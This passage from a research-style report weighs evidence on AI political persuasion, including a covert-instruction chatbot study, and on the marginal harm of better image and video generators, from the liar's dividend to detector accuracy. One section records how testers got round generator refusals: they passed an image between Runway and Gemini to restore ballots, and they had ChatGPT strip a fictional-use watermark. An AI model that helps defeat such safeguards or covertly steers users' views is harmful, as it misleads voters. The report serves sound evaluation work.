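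Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much AI changes people's ordinary political opinions. Only some of them also check whether the AI's claims were true.

### Propaganda articles by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in a December 2021 survey of 8,221 Americans. Participants read short articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns, or GPT-3's articles on the same topics. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. On average, 24.4% of people who had read nothing on the topic agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

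GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points compared with no article, four points less than the propagandists' own writing did. The comparison with human writing is more relevant to marginal harm, because the campaigns already had writers. Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers gave GPT-3 better instructions and counted only the best of three articles on each topic. That figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, since the researchers used the survey's own results to pick the best articles.

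Wack and colleagues found that the articles on DCWeekly also stayed about as persuasive after the site adopted AI. AI has therefore mainly saved labour in producing written propaganda.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can do something an article can't, which is reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The study, which also appeared in *Science*, covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then varied the features that people most often expect to make AI persuasive:

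| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

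Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, could increase persuasion more. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table differed only in their post-training. The reward model was a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

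This could make strong persuasion available to campaigns that AI companies refuse to serve. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers trained it on 56,283 persuasive conversations. A campaign would have to collect similar data and find a model to train.

Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, explain that people expected more because tailoring a message to each voter used to require someone to profile the voter and write the message, and a language model can do both. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models a participant's initial opinion, reasons and demographic details, the gain never exceeded one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly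 more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear gain from interaction either, which conflicts with the larger British study. Neither study tested a chatbot that had known someone for months.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

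The false claims seem to have been a by-product. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A campaign to change people's opinions on a policy may therefore gain nothing by lying, though a campaign to spread a particular falsehood still has to lie.

### Chatbots before real elections

People hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that the effect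 was not huge but was substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day:

| Candidate | Gap in vote share between the two chatbots (points) | Rise after a chat with the candidate's own chatbot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump (US) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.0 |
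| Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The first column of figures compares people who spoke to rival chatbots, so it combines two opposing effects. The last column is closer to what one campaign could achieve alone. In Poland, the gaps were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

Americans' opinions may have shifted less because they already knew so much about Harris and Trump. Consistent with this explanation, chatbots in a related Massachusetts experiment shifted opinion on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs by more than ten points.

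Facts again seemed to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre had to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on his vote fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The chatbots sometimes made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more such claims in all three countries.

These are stated intentions, not votes. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. People targeted by a covert campaign would not have that warning, but they also would not have agreed to listen.

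### Petitions, donations and expert rivals

A campaign may want people to act, and changing their opinions is not always the way to achieve that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to a chatbot, then asked them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required a name and email address. Persuasive chatbots increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about something non-political.

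In the experiment, providing information was the best of the chatbot's eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting petition signatures. Most of the gain in signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Deception campaigns often reach people who already agree with them, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did in 2016, so their inability to convert opponents may limit them less than it seems. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could get sympathisers to do something difficult or dangerous.

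Skilled people are the obvious substitute for a persuasive chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

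The advantage came largely from speed and length. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants also had little sense of when the AI or a debater was misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

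A campaign can replace a generated clip with old footage of an explosion at little cost, but it can't replace a million expert conversations so easily. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. So the premise that substitutes would have served campaigns about as well is weaker for conversation than for pictures, provided people are willing to talk.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The experiments so far paid people to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when politics has to come up on its own. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

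The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, and only when the conversation gave it a natural opening, such as a discussion of jobs or money. The others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

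The hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The true hidden effect could easily be zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom found an opening to discuss basic income. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

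Low exposure can't explain the whole difference. Among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. The messages were weaker, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The hidden effect also had more time to fade, because the researchers measured the open effect immediately. But even among people whose last opening came within a day of the survey, the hidden effect was less than a third of the open effect.

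Even this restrained approach made users somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

The study covers one issue and one set of instructions. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, or have it raise the subject more often. On the other hand, the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. A campaign on abortion or immigration would have fewer opportunities, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

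### From an experiment to a campaign

Effects also fade. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees by about 13 points at first and 5 points about a month later. Other experiments found a similar decline:

| Experiment | Time after the conversation | Share of the effect left |
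|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US election | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | About 38% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI against experts | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last experiment, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank to 1.5 points.

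Chen and colleagues also measured uptake, the share of people who start a conversation when a campaign invites them. They advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.885%) sent at least two messages.

With these figures, an illustrative example can turn an experimental effect into a change in public opinion:

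people still persuaded = N × u × e × k

The number of people who stay persuaded is the number who see the campaign's advertisement, multiplied by the share who go on to have a conversation, the immediate effect and the share of that effect that remains. Suppose a million people see the advertisement. About 8,850 have a conversation, and a 13-point effect wins over about 1,150 of them. A month later, 5 points remain, or about 440 people, which is 0.04% of those who saw the advertisement. If only 14% of the effect were left after ten months, the number would be about 160.

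The calculation is generous in assuming that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. Chen and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that Meta users engaged less. But the calculation may be too strict in another way, because a campaign could talk to the same people repeatedly. Nobody has yet measured whether repeated open conversations have a larger effect.

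Chen and colleagues estimated that a lasting change costs $48–74 per voter by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while the video would have only 1% of its experimental effect. The 12 experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14% for video. At 14%, video would cost about $7 per voter, so the chatbot's cost advantage depends on the 1% assumption.

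The result changes if the persuader controls a chatbot that people already use. If the chatbot had a million users and the 1-point effect from the field experiment, it would change 10,000 opinions, more than 20 times as many as the advertisement achieved after a month, despite a much smaller effect per person. The true number could be zero, and it would probably fall over time. Still, the calculation shows why an AI company, or a government with power over one, could be in a stronger position than an outside campaign. Outsiders might try to influence the websites that chatbots take their answers from. Velez and colleagues think this could have larger effects than their own hidden instructions, but they didn't test it.

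People also raise politics with chatbots by choice, which removes the problem of uptake, but so far they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The total is still large because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. But those who ask about politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

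Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, and their effects may partly cancel. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her vote by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. No participant spoke to both, so the net effect is unknown. Equal access may not produce balance, because AI companies can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. A covert campaign on an obscure subject, such as American motives in Syria, might also face no organised opponent.

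For mass persuasion, these results only partly support the premise that other inputs limit campaigns. The difficulty of changing minds does limit them, and AI reduces it once a conversation has begun. But getting people into the conversation is now harder than changing their minds, and a more persuasive model does little to help with that. Fraud is different because the victim has already replied and only has to stay convinced until the payment goes through. None of these experiments tested fraud.

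### How developers rank the risk

OpenAI originally treated persuasion as one of the dangerous capabilities to test before releasing a model, and in 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium risk". Chen and colleagues criticised the rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were. Such judgements seldom match how much a message changes opinions.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs these tests. It kept the categories for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

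Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm.

The experiments give some support to both decisions. AI can outperform champion debaters, which is a reason to keep measuring the capability, as DeepMind's threshold requires. But the same instruction to persuade can have a large or negligible effect depending on how people encounter the chatbot, and testing the model alone would not show this. OpenAI's investigations of misuse come closer to addressing that problem, although they can start only after a campaign has begun.

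Some persuasion tests involve no people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had language models try to change the opinion of a "voter" played by another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. This is an inexpensive way to compare models, but a chatbot changing its answer after a few messages is weak evidence of how a human voter would respond.

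## Forecasting the marginal harm of better generators

Testing a model before release can show what it can do, but forecasting the harm it will cause also requires estimating what would happen without it. Suppose a company is about to release a video generator that is better than any in use. The right baseline for deciding whether to release it is a world in which people keep using existing generators, old footage, editing software and actors over the same period. Comparing the release with a world that never had generators would attribute to the new model all the harm that its predecessors already make possible.

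Against that baseline, marginal harm has four parts:

marginal harm = A × g + R × (g − o) + U × (g − e) + D

A is the number of deceptive items that nobody would otherwise have made, and g is the average harm from an item made with the new generator. R is the number of items that replace real or edited media, where each replaced item would have done harm o. U is the number of items that people would have made anyway with an existing generator, each doing harm e. D is the extra harm from people disbelieving real evidence. The terms containing A, R, U and D represent, in order, added deception, replacement of older methods, more convincing deception, and doubt.

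If a generated explosion misleads as many people as the old clip it replaces, g − o is zero, and thousands of such switches add no harm. The difference can also be negative. In Weikmann and colleagues' experiment, an edited video of Ursula von der Leyen raised belief in a false claim somewhat more than a deepfake did, so a campaign that switched to the deepfake for convenience might have become less effective. A count of generated items combines A, R and U and omits D.

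### The forecasts for 2024

In early 2024, many people expected AI to fill that year's elections with fakes. Fortune (2024) reported a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago in which most American adults feared that AI tools would increase the spread of false information during the campaign. Such expectations are hard to score because they rarely came with numbers. A prediction that AI will increase the spread of false information, for example, would be correct however small the increase.

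Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the best-known figure on what followed in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024). He wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms around that year's major elections, including those in the United States, India, Britain, Brazil and the European Union.

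The numerator covers only AI content about elections, politics and social topics, while the denominator covers fact-checked misinformation on every subject. If a third of the misinformation had been about those topics, AI's share of that third could have been almost 3%. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) notes that the ratings came from Meta's partner fact-checkers, so the figure leaves out anything they missed or didn't choose to check. The figure also counts ratings instead of views, and Meta had an interest in a low number. Still, none of these problems could plausibly hide a very large volume of AI-generated misinformation.

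Other evidence from the American campaign agrees with Meta's. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, found that viral falsehoods about voting relied mostly on text posts and on videos or images taken out of context. A Russian network hired a woman to claim on camera that Kamala Harris had committed a hit-and-run. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, an American intelligence body, said AI had not "revolutionized" foreign operations, and Clegg reported that covert networks had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content.

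The forecasts of a flood of synthetic media were therefore wrong for 2024, but there are two possible explanations. Campaigns may have had no need for generated media, as Kapoor and Narayanan concluded from their 78 cases, or laws and safeguards may have limited its use. Sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, and Daniel Schiff, a technology policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that such efforts had mattered. The fake Biden robocall took 20 minutes and $1 to make, but the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which anyone thinking of repeating it had to consider.

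Requests that Meta's image generator refused are a rough measure of unmet demand. In the month before the US election, it rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Vance, Harris, Walz and Biden. But Meta didn't say what people wanted the pictures for, and many of the requests were probably jokes. Some people would have tried several times, or got their picture from another generator.

By 2026, realistic video generators were widely available, and Science Feedback notes that several large platforms had cut back fact-checking or their disinformation teams in early 2025. American campaigns had gone from spending almost nothing on videos with AI content to spending heavily on them, and AI's share of European fact-checks had peaked at 20%. The closest later figures for Meta's platforms come from Science Feedback, which found generated visuals in 7% of misinformation posts on Facebook and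 2.6% on Instagram in October 2025. Those figures cover four European countries and reflect views, so they don't show exactly how much the share had grown since Clegg's statement.

People who expected generated media to become common in politics were thus about two years early. Anyone who used the quiet 2024 elections to forecast the next ones would have badly underestimated its use. The growth in use doesn't confirm the separate prediction that generated media would do great harm.

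### Added items or replacements

In the Community Notes data, both AI-generated images and video jumped after major model releases. Chrysidis and colleagues point to increases after OpenAI made DALL-E 3, and later GPT-4o's image generation, more widely available. They describe this as a correlation. The pattern is consistent with new generators adding deception, but also with several other explanations.

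Companies release generators so often that a jump in almost any month will follow one. A release also makes people look harder for AI images, so volunteers may write more notes even if the number of fakes hasn't changed. And the extra items could be replacements. If a release adds 100 generated posts about a war while miscaptioned posts about it fall by 100, the campaigns have changed their method but not their output. The replacement rate is

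replacement rate = fall in other misleading items / rise in generated items

A rate of 1 means that every generated item replaces a miscaptioned or edited one, and a rate of 0 means that every generated item is an addition. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many miscaptioned and edited items would have appeared if the generator had not been released. Edited media on X stayed roughly level while generated media grew, which suggests that generators didn't simply replace Photoshop. But edited media might have grown if there had been no generators, and the number of people writing notes could also have changed.

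Even truly additional items may do little harm. After adjusting for how common likes, reposts and replies are, Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts attracted relatively more likes, while miscaptioned posts attracted relatively more reposts and replies. A like can mean that someone believed a picture or just enjoyed it, but a repost at least shows the picture to more people.

Science Feedback's two surveys of European platforms, from spring and October 2025, come closer to a test because they measure all misinformation as a share of what people saw on contentious topics. On TikTok, that share rose from about 20% to 25%. Since 24% of the later misinformation contained generated visuals, the 25% can be split into AI and other misinformation, and the same can be done for YouTube:

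| Platform | All misinformation, spring | All misinformation, October | With AI visuals, October | Other misinformation, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 19.0% |
| YouTube | about 8.5% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 10.0% |

The spring survey didn't measure AI misinformation on TikTok, so its contribution to the later increase is unknown. If there was none in the spring, AI misinformation rose by six points while other misinformation fell from 20% to 19%, which means it added to other misinformation and replaced almost none of it. If AI misinformation was already at 4%, it rose by only two points while other misinformation rose by three, from 16% to 19%. In that case, most of the increase had nothing to do with generators.

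The evidence is firmer for YouTube, where generated visuals can't explain the whole increase in misinformation. Even if there was no AI misinformation there in the spring, other misinformation would still have risen by about 1.5 points.

A change in method may also explain part of the rise on TikTok and YouTube. According to PPC Land, TikTok granted access to its research interface too late for the spring measurement, and YouTube hadn't responded. In October, the researchers had access to both and added the resulting posts to their sample. Misinformation clearly increased only on these two platforms and stayed broadly stable on Facebook, Instagram and X. The new data may not have caused the rise, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the five extra points on TikTok as a clean measurement. It remains plausible that synthetic media added to misinformation on TikTok rather than replacing other kinds,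 particularly in the case of cheap health videos with invented doctors, which had few equally cheap substitutes.

### How much better fakes can get

A generator that already fools most people has little room to fool more. Experiments with recent video models show roughly how much room is left. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants judged 57% of Veo 3 clips and 64% of genuine clips to be real. A perfect imitation would presumably be judged real as often as a genuine clip, which would raise the Veo 3 figure by a factor of 64/57, or about 1.12. In Shykula and colleagues' results for clips of people speaking in public, participants judged 47% of generated clips and 76% of genuine ones to be real, which leaves room for an increase by a factor of about 1.62.

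These ceilings are probably too high for ordinary viewers. Participants in such experiments know that some clips are fake and look for flaws, whereas people scrolling through a feed mostly don't. The best generators have also improved since the experiments were run.

Better generators may be a bigger problem for fact-checkers than for viewers. Glitches exposed the AI content in most of the Full Fact checks that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied. If the next generator removes those glitches, a fake could circulate for longer before anyone corrects it, even if the average viewer finds it no more convincing than earlier fakes.

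Generators could also improve in what they can depict. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, said in March 2026 that generative AI still couldn't convincingly fabricate just any event in a real location with full consistency. A model that could show the same invented attack from five phones, with the correct street behind it each time, would defeat the usual method of comparing several recordings, which old footage can't do. Generators could still improve at live conversation too.

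From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested how easily anyone can get a false election image. Ahmed, one of its researchers, reports that six chatbots all declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked for false images, video or audio produced something convincing. The results included a person stuffing a pile of postal ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

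Some of the refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. One version of ChatGPT would make the memo only with a watermark calling it fictional, but the faster version removed the watermark on request.

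The researchers repeated the image tests in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark. Meta AI now made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had become stricter and offered cartoons instead of realistic pictures.

The tests show that someone who wanted a false election picture in 2026 could already get a good one at little or no cost, so a slightly more lifelike model adds almost nothing for that purpose. They don't show how many people make such images or whether voters believe them, and the researchers themselves judged what was convincing. The October results also show that a company can make harm more or less likely by changing a product's rules without making the model more capable, which a forecast based only on image quality would miss. A better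 generator with strict rules could even reduce the number of fakes if people moved to it from a looser one, although anyone determined to deceive could stay with the old one.

### When people disbelieve real evidence

Better generators can do harm by making it easier to dismiss real footage as fake. In 2019, a video showed Gabon's president in good health, and the claim that it was a deepfake helped set off an unsuccessful military coup.

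Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) mention that case in *The Liar's Dividend*, which tests whether politicians can escape blame in this way. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript, and in two of the experiments others watched the roughly ten-second video.

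In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

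| Evidence of the scandal | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text (four experiments combined) | Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations | Support rose by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | Support rose by 0.14 standard deviations |

A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers. Political psychologists regard an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as medium-sized. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false denial. The denials also worked on supporters of the other party, but less well.

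They mostly failed against video, which is reassuring about the period before good generators. The exception in November 2022 might mean this protection was already weakening, since the proportion of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. But the later experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalties are strong, and used a different survey company's participants. Schiff and colleagues couldn't determine which of these differences mattered.

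The text results depend less on AI than the term "liar's dividend" suggests, because a politician can call a written story false whether or not deepfakes exist. In a separate experiment, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial. If a plain denial does nearly as well, most of the benefit comes from denying the story rather than from the public's fear of fakes. The claims also had no significant effect on trust in the media. So better generators could increase the dividend mainly for video and audio, where the experiments found the smallest effects and are now the most out of date.

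Some politicians have dismissed real evidence as AI-generated. In 2024, Trump said that a genuine crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Neither case shows whether the claim won the politician any support.

### Netanyahu's real videos

During the war with Iran, people used the same doubt against a politician. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces a rumour that began on 9 March 2026 with false reports that an Iranian missile had killed the brother of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Three days later, Netanyahu gave a press conference. Social media users claimed that a still from it showed six fingers on his hand, an illusion created by the bulge of his palm, and concluded that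 the video was AI-generated and that he was dead.

On 15 March, Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumour and held up his hands. Sceptics objected that his coffee didn't spill. He posted another video the next day, and they objected that his ring disappeared. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that X's chatbot, Grok, called the press conference and the café video fake, and that a Community Note on the outdoor video called it fake too. Three independent teams of experts examined the café video and found no significant evidence of manipulation. The café had also posted its own pictures of the visit.

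The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, and EDMO listed the story among the four most widely circulated falsehoods in the EU that month. That count includes jokes and corrections, so it doesn't measure belief. Generated media played only a secondary role. An AI-generated video showed a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble, but a post with 8.3 million views used a real interview in which someone called the US treasury secretary away to see the president.

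This shows that doubt can discredit genuine video, at least among people who want to believe otherwise. It wasn't strictly a liar's dividend, because nobody escaped blame. Tal Hagin, the open-source analyst, told Chowdhury that when people learned the claim about the fingers was wrong, they moved on to the next supposed flaw. Netanyahu's account had also posted a video with an AI-generated Farsi voice at the start of the war, which gave sceptics a reason to suspect the later videos.

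The mistaken Community Note also shows why, as Brookings recognized about its own count, a rise in notes about AI could partly reflect more doubt about real footage.

Doubt can grow even if no more fakes circulate, because it depends on what people think generators can do. A widely reported demonstration of a new model might be enough to increase it. Better generators could also change the arguments sceptics make. The story about six fingers relied on a well-known flaw of older generators. Once generators stop making such mistakes, sceptics can no longer point to them, but they can say that the absence of mistakes proves nothing. Gregory calls this an "instant alibi" for anyone who wants to deny a real missile strike or the deaths of civilians.

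Even here, generators have an older substitute, since people can dismiss real footage by calling it old. After the strike on the school in Minab, Grok's answers for hours attributed a real picture of the destruction to a 2021 attack in Kabul, the EBU reported. Spain's foreign minister made a similar claim about pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017. Calling footage old is easier to disprove than calling it AI-generated, and the marginal effect of generators on doubt is the difference in how much doubt the two excuses create.

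One harm is already occurring, regardless of what the public believes. Human rights groups working with WITNESS now have real footage of conflicts authenticated before anyone has challenged it, because they assume someone will. This takes time they could spend documenting abuses.

### Three scenarios

An invented forecast can show how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that without a new video generator, deception in some future war would do 100 units of harm, with 70 from real and edited media, 20 from existing generators, and 10 from disbelief in real evidence. Suppose also that harm rises in proportion to the share of viewers who believe a clip is real, which is a strong simplification.

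In the close substitutes scenario, campaigns use the new generator for scenes they could have illustrated anyway. They replace 30 units' worth of old footage with generated footage that works equally well. The 20 units that already came from generators grow by a factor of 1.12, the ceiling from the Veo 3 experiment.

In the no substitutes scenario, the new model makes generated videos of people speaking to a camera fully convincing. The number of generated items doubles, none of the additional ones replaces anything, and each item does 1.62 times as much harm as before. In the spreading doubt scenario, the number and quality of fakes stay the same, but people challenge twice as many real recordings and twice as many viewers accept each challenge. Harm from disbelief therefore rises from 10 units to 40.

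| Part of marginal harm | Close substitutes | No substitutes | Spreading doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added deception | 0 | 32.4 | 0 |
| Replacement of older methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More convincing deception | 2.4 | 12.4 | 0 |
| Doubt about real evidence | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 2.4 | 44.8 | 30 |

Generated media's share of the harm from deceptive media can be a misleading guide to changes in total harm. With close substitutes, the share rises from 22% to 57%, but total harm rises by only 2.4%. In the spreading doubt scenario, harm rises by 30% while the share doesn't change.

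An unsure forecaster can weight the scenarios by probability. For war footage, where old clips are plentiful, one might assign a 70% probability to close substitutes, 10% to no substitutes and 20% to spreading doubt. The expected marginal harm is then about 12 units, and more than 10 of them come from the two less likely scenarios. For live impersonation, the no substitutes scenario deserves much more weight.

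The view that generated and miscaptioned media are close substitutes would deserve more weight if miscaptioned posts fell as generated ones rose while total views of misinformation stayed level, or if old footage replaced generated clips when a popular generator closed. An experiment could test this more directly by showing different groups the same false claim with a miscaptioned clip, an edited clip or a clip from the newest generator, particularly if it measured belief and sharing.

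If misinformation on TikTok rose again while misinformation made without AI held steady, that would be evidence for the no substitutes scenario, provided the survey measured AI use and collected posts in the same way both times. In fraud, losses from live impersonation growing faster than losses from hacked accounts and ordinary phone calls would suggest the same. Reports of people succeeding at deceptions they had previously failed at would also be evidence.

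The most useful study of whether better generators spread doubt about real footage would repeat Schiff and colleagues' video experiments with people who have seen what current generators can do. If false claims of fakery now protected politicians against video as well as they did against text, forecasters should give this scenario much more weight. Fact-checkers could help by separately recording cases where people call real footage AI-generated, since current counts can combine these with other articles about AI.

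## Detection, labels and the alternatives compared

Even a perfect forecast of the harm from better generators would leave open which defences deserve the money. A platform could spend its next million dollars on software that recognises AI-generated images, on fact-checkers who trace old footage, or on staff who close fake accounts. One way to compare such measures is

harm averted per unit of cost = (share of harm the measure can reach × effectiveness × uptake) / cost

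The share of harm a measure can reach is the fraction caused by the kind of deception it works on. Effectiveness is the fraction of that harm it prevents when used. Uptake is how often people use it, so even a very accurate detector prevents no harm if nobody uses it.

Of the misleading images on X, 16.3% are AI-generated and 60.2% are miscaptioned. A detector of AI images could reach the first group, and a tool that checks whether a picture fits its caption could reach the second. If harm were proportional to these counts, and the tools had equal cost and uptake, the detector would have to be 3.7 times as effective as the caption checker to do as much good. The true ratio could be very different, because counts are a poor guide to harm. The caption checker is also useless against a fraud that depends on a cloned voice.

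The rule leaves out any harm the measure causes, such as when a platform labels a real photograph as fake. Measures also overlap, so recognising a fake voice saves no extra money if the bank would have stopped the payment anyway.

### How well detectors recognise generated images

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from X. Half were AI-generated, and half were miscaptioned photographs, which served as the authentic images. Three systems are specialised detectors that look for traces of generation. The other three are general-purpose AI models, which the researchers asked to label each image "AI" or "real".

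| System | Type | Generated images caught (sensitivity) | Authentic images wrongly flagged (false alarm rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Specialised | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | General | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

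Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The detectors may be slightly more accurate than measured, since about 9% of the "AI-generated" labels did not match a manual check. Gemma 3 also helped label the images, which could inflate its result.

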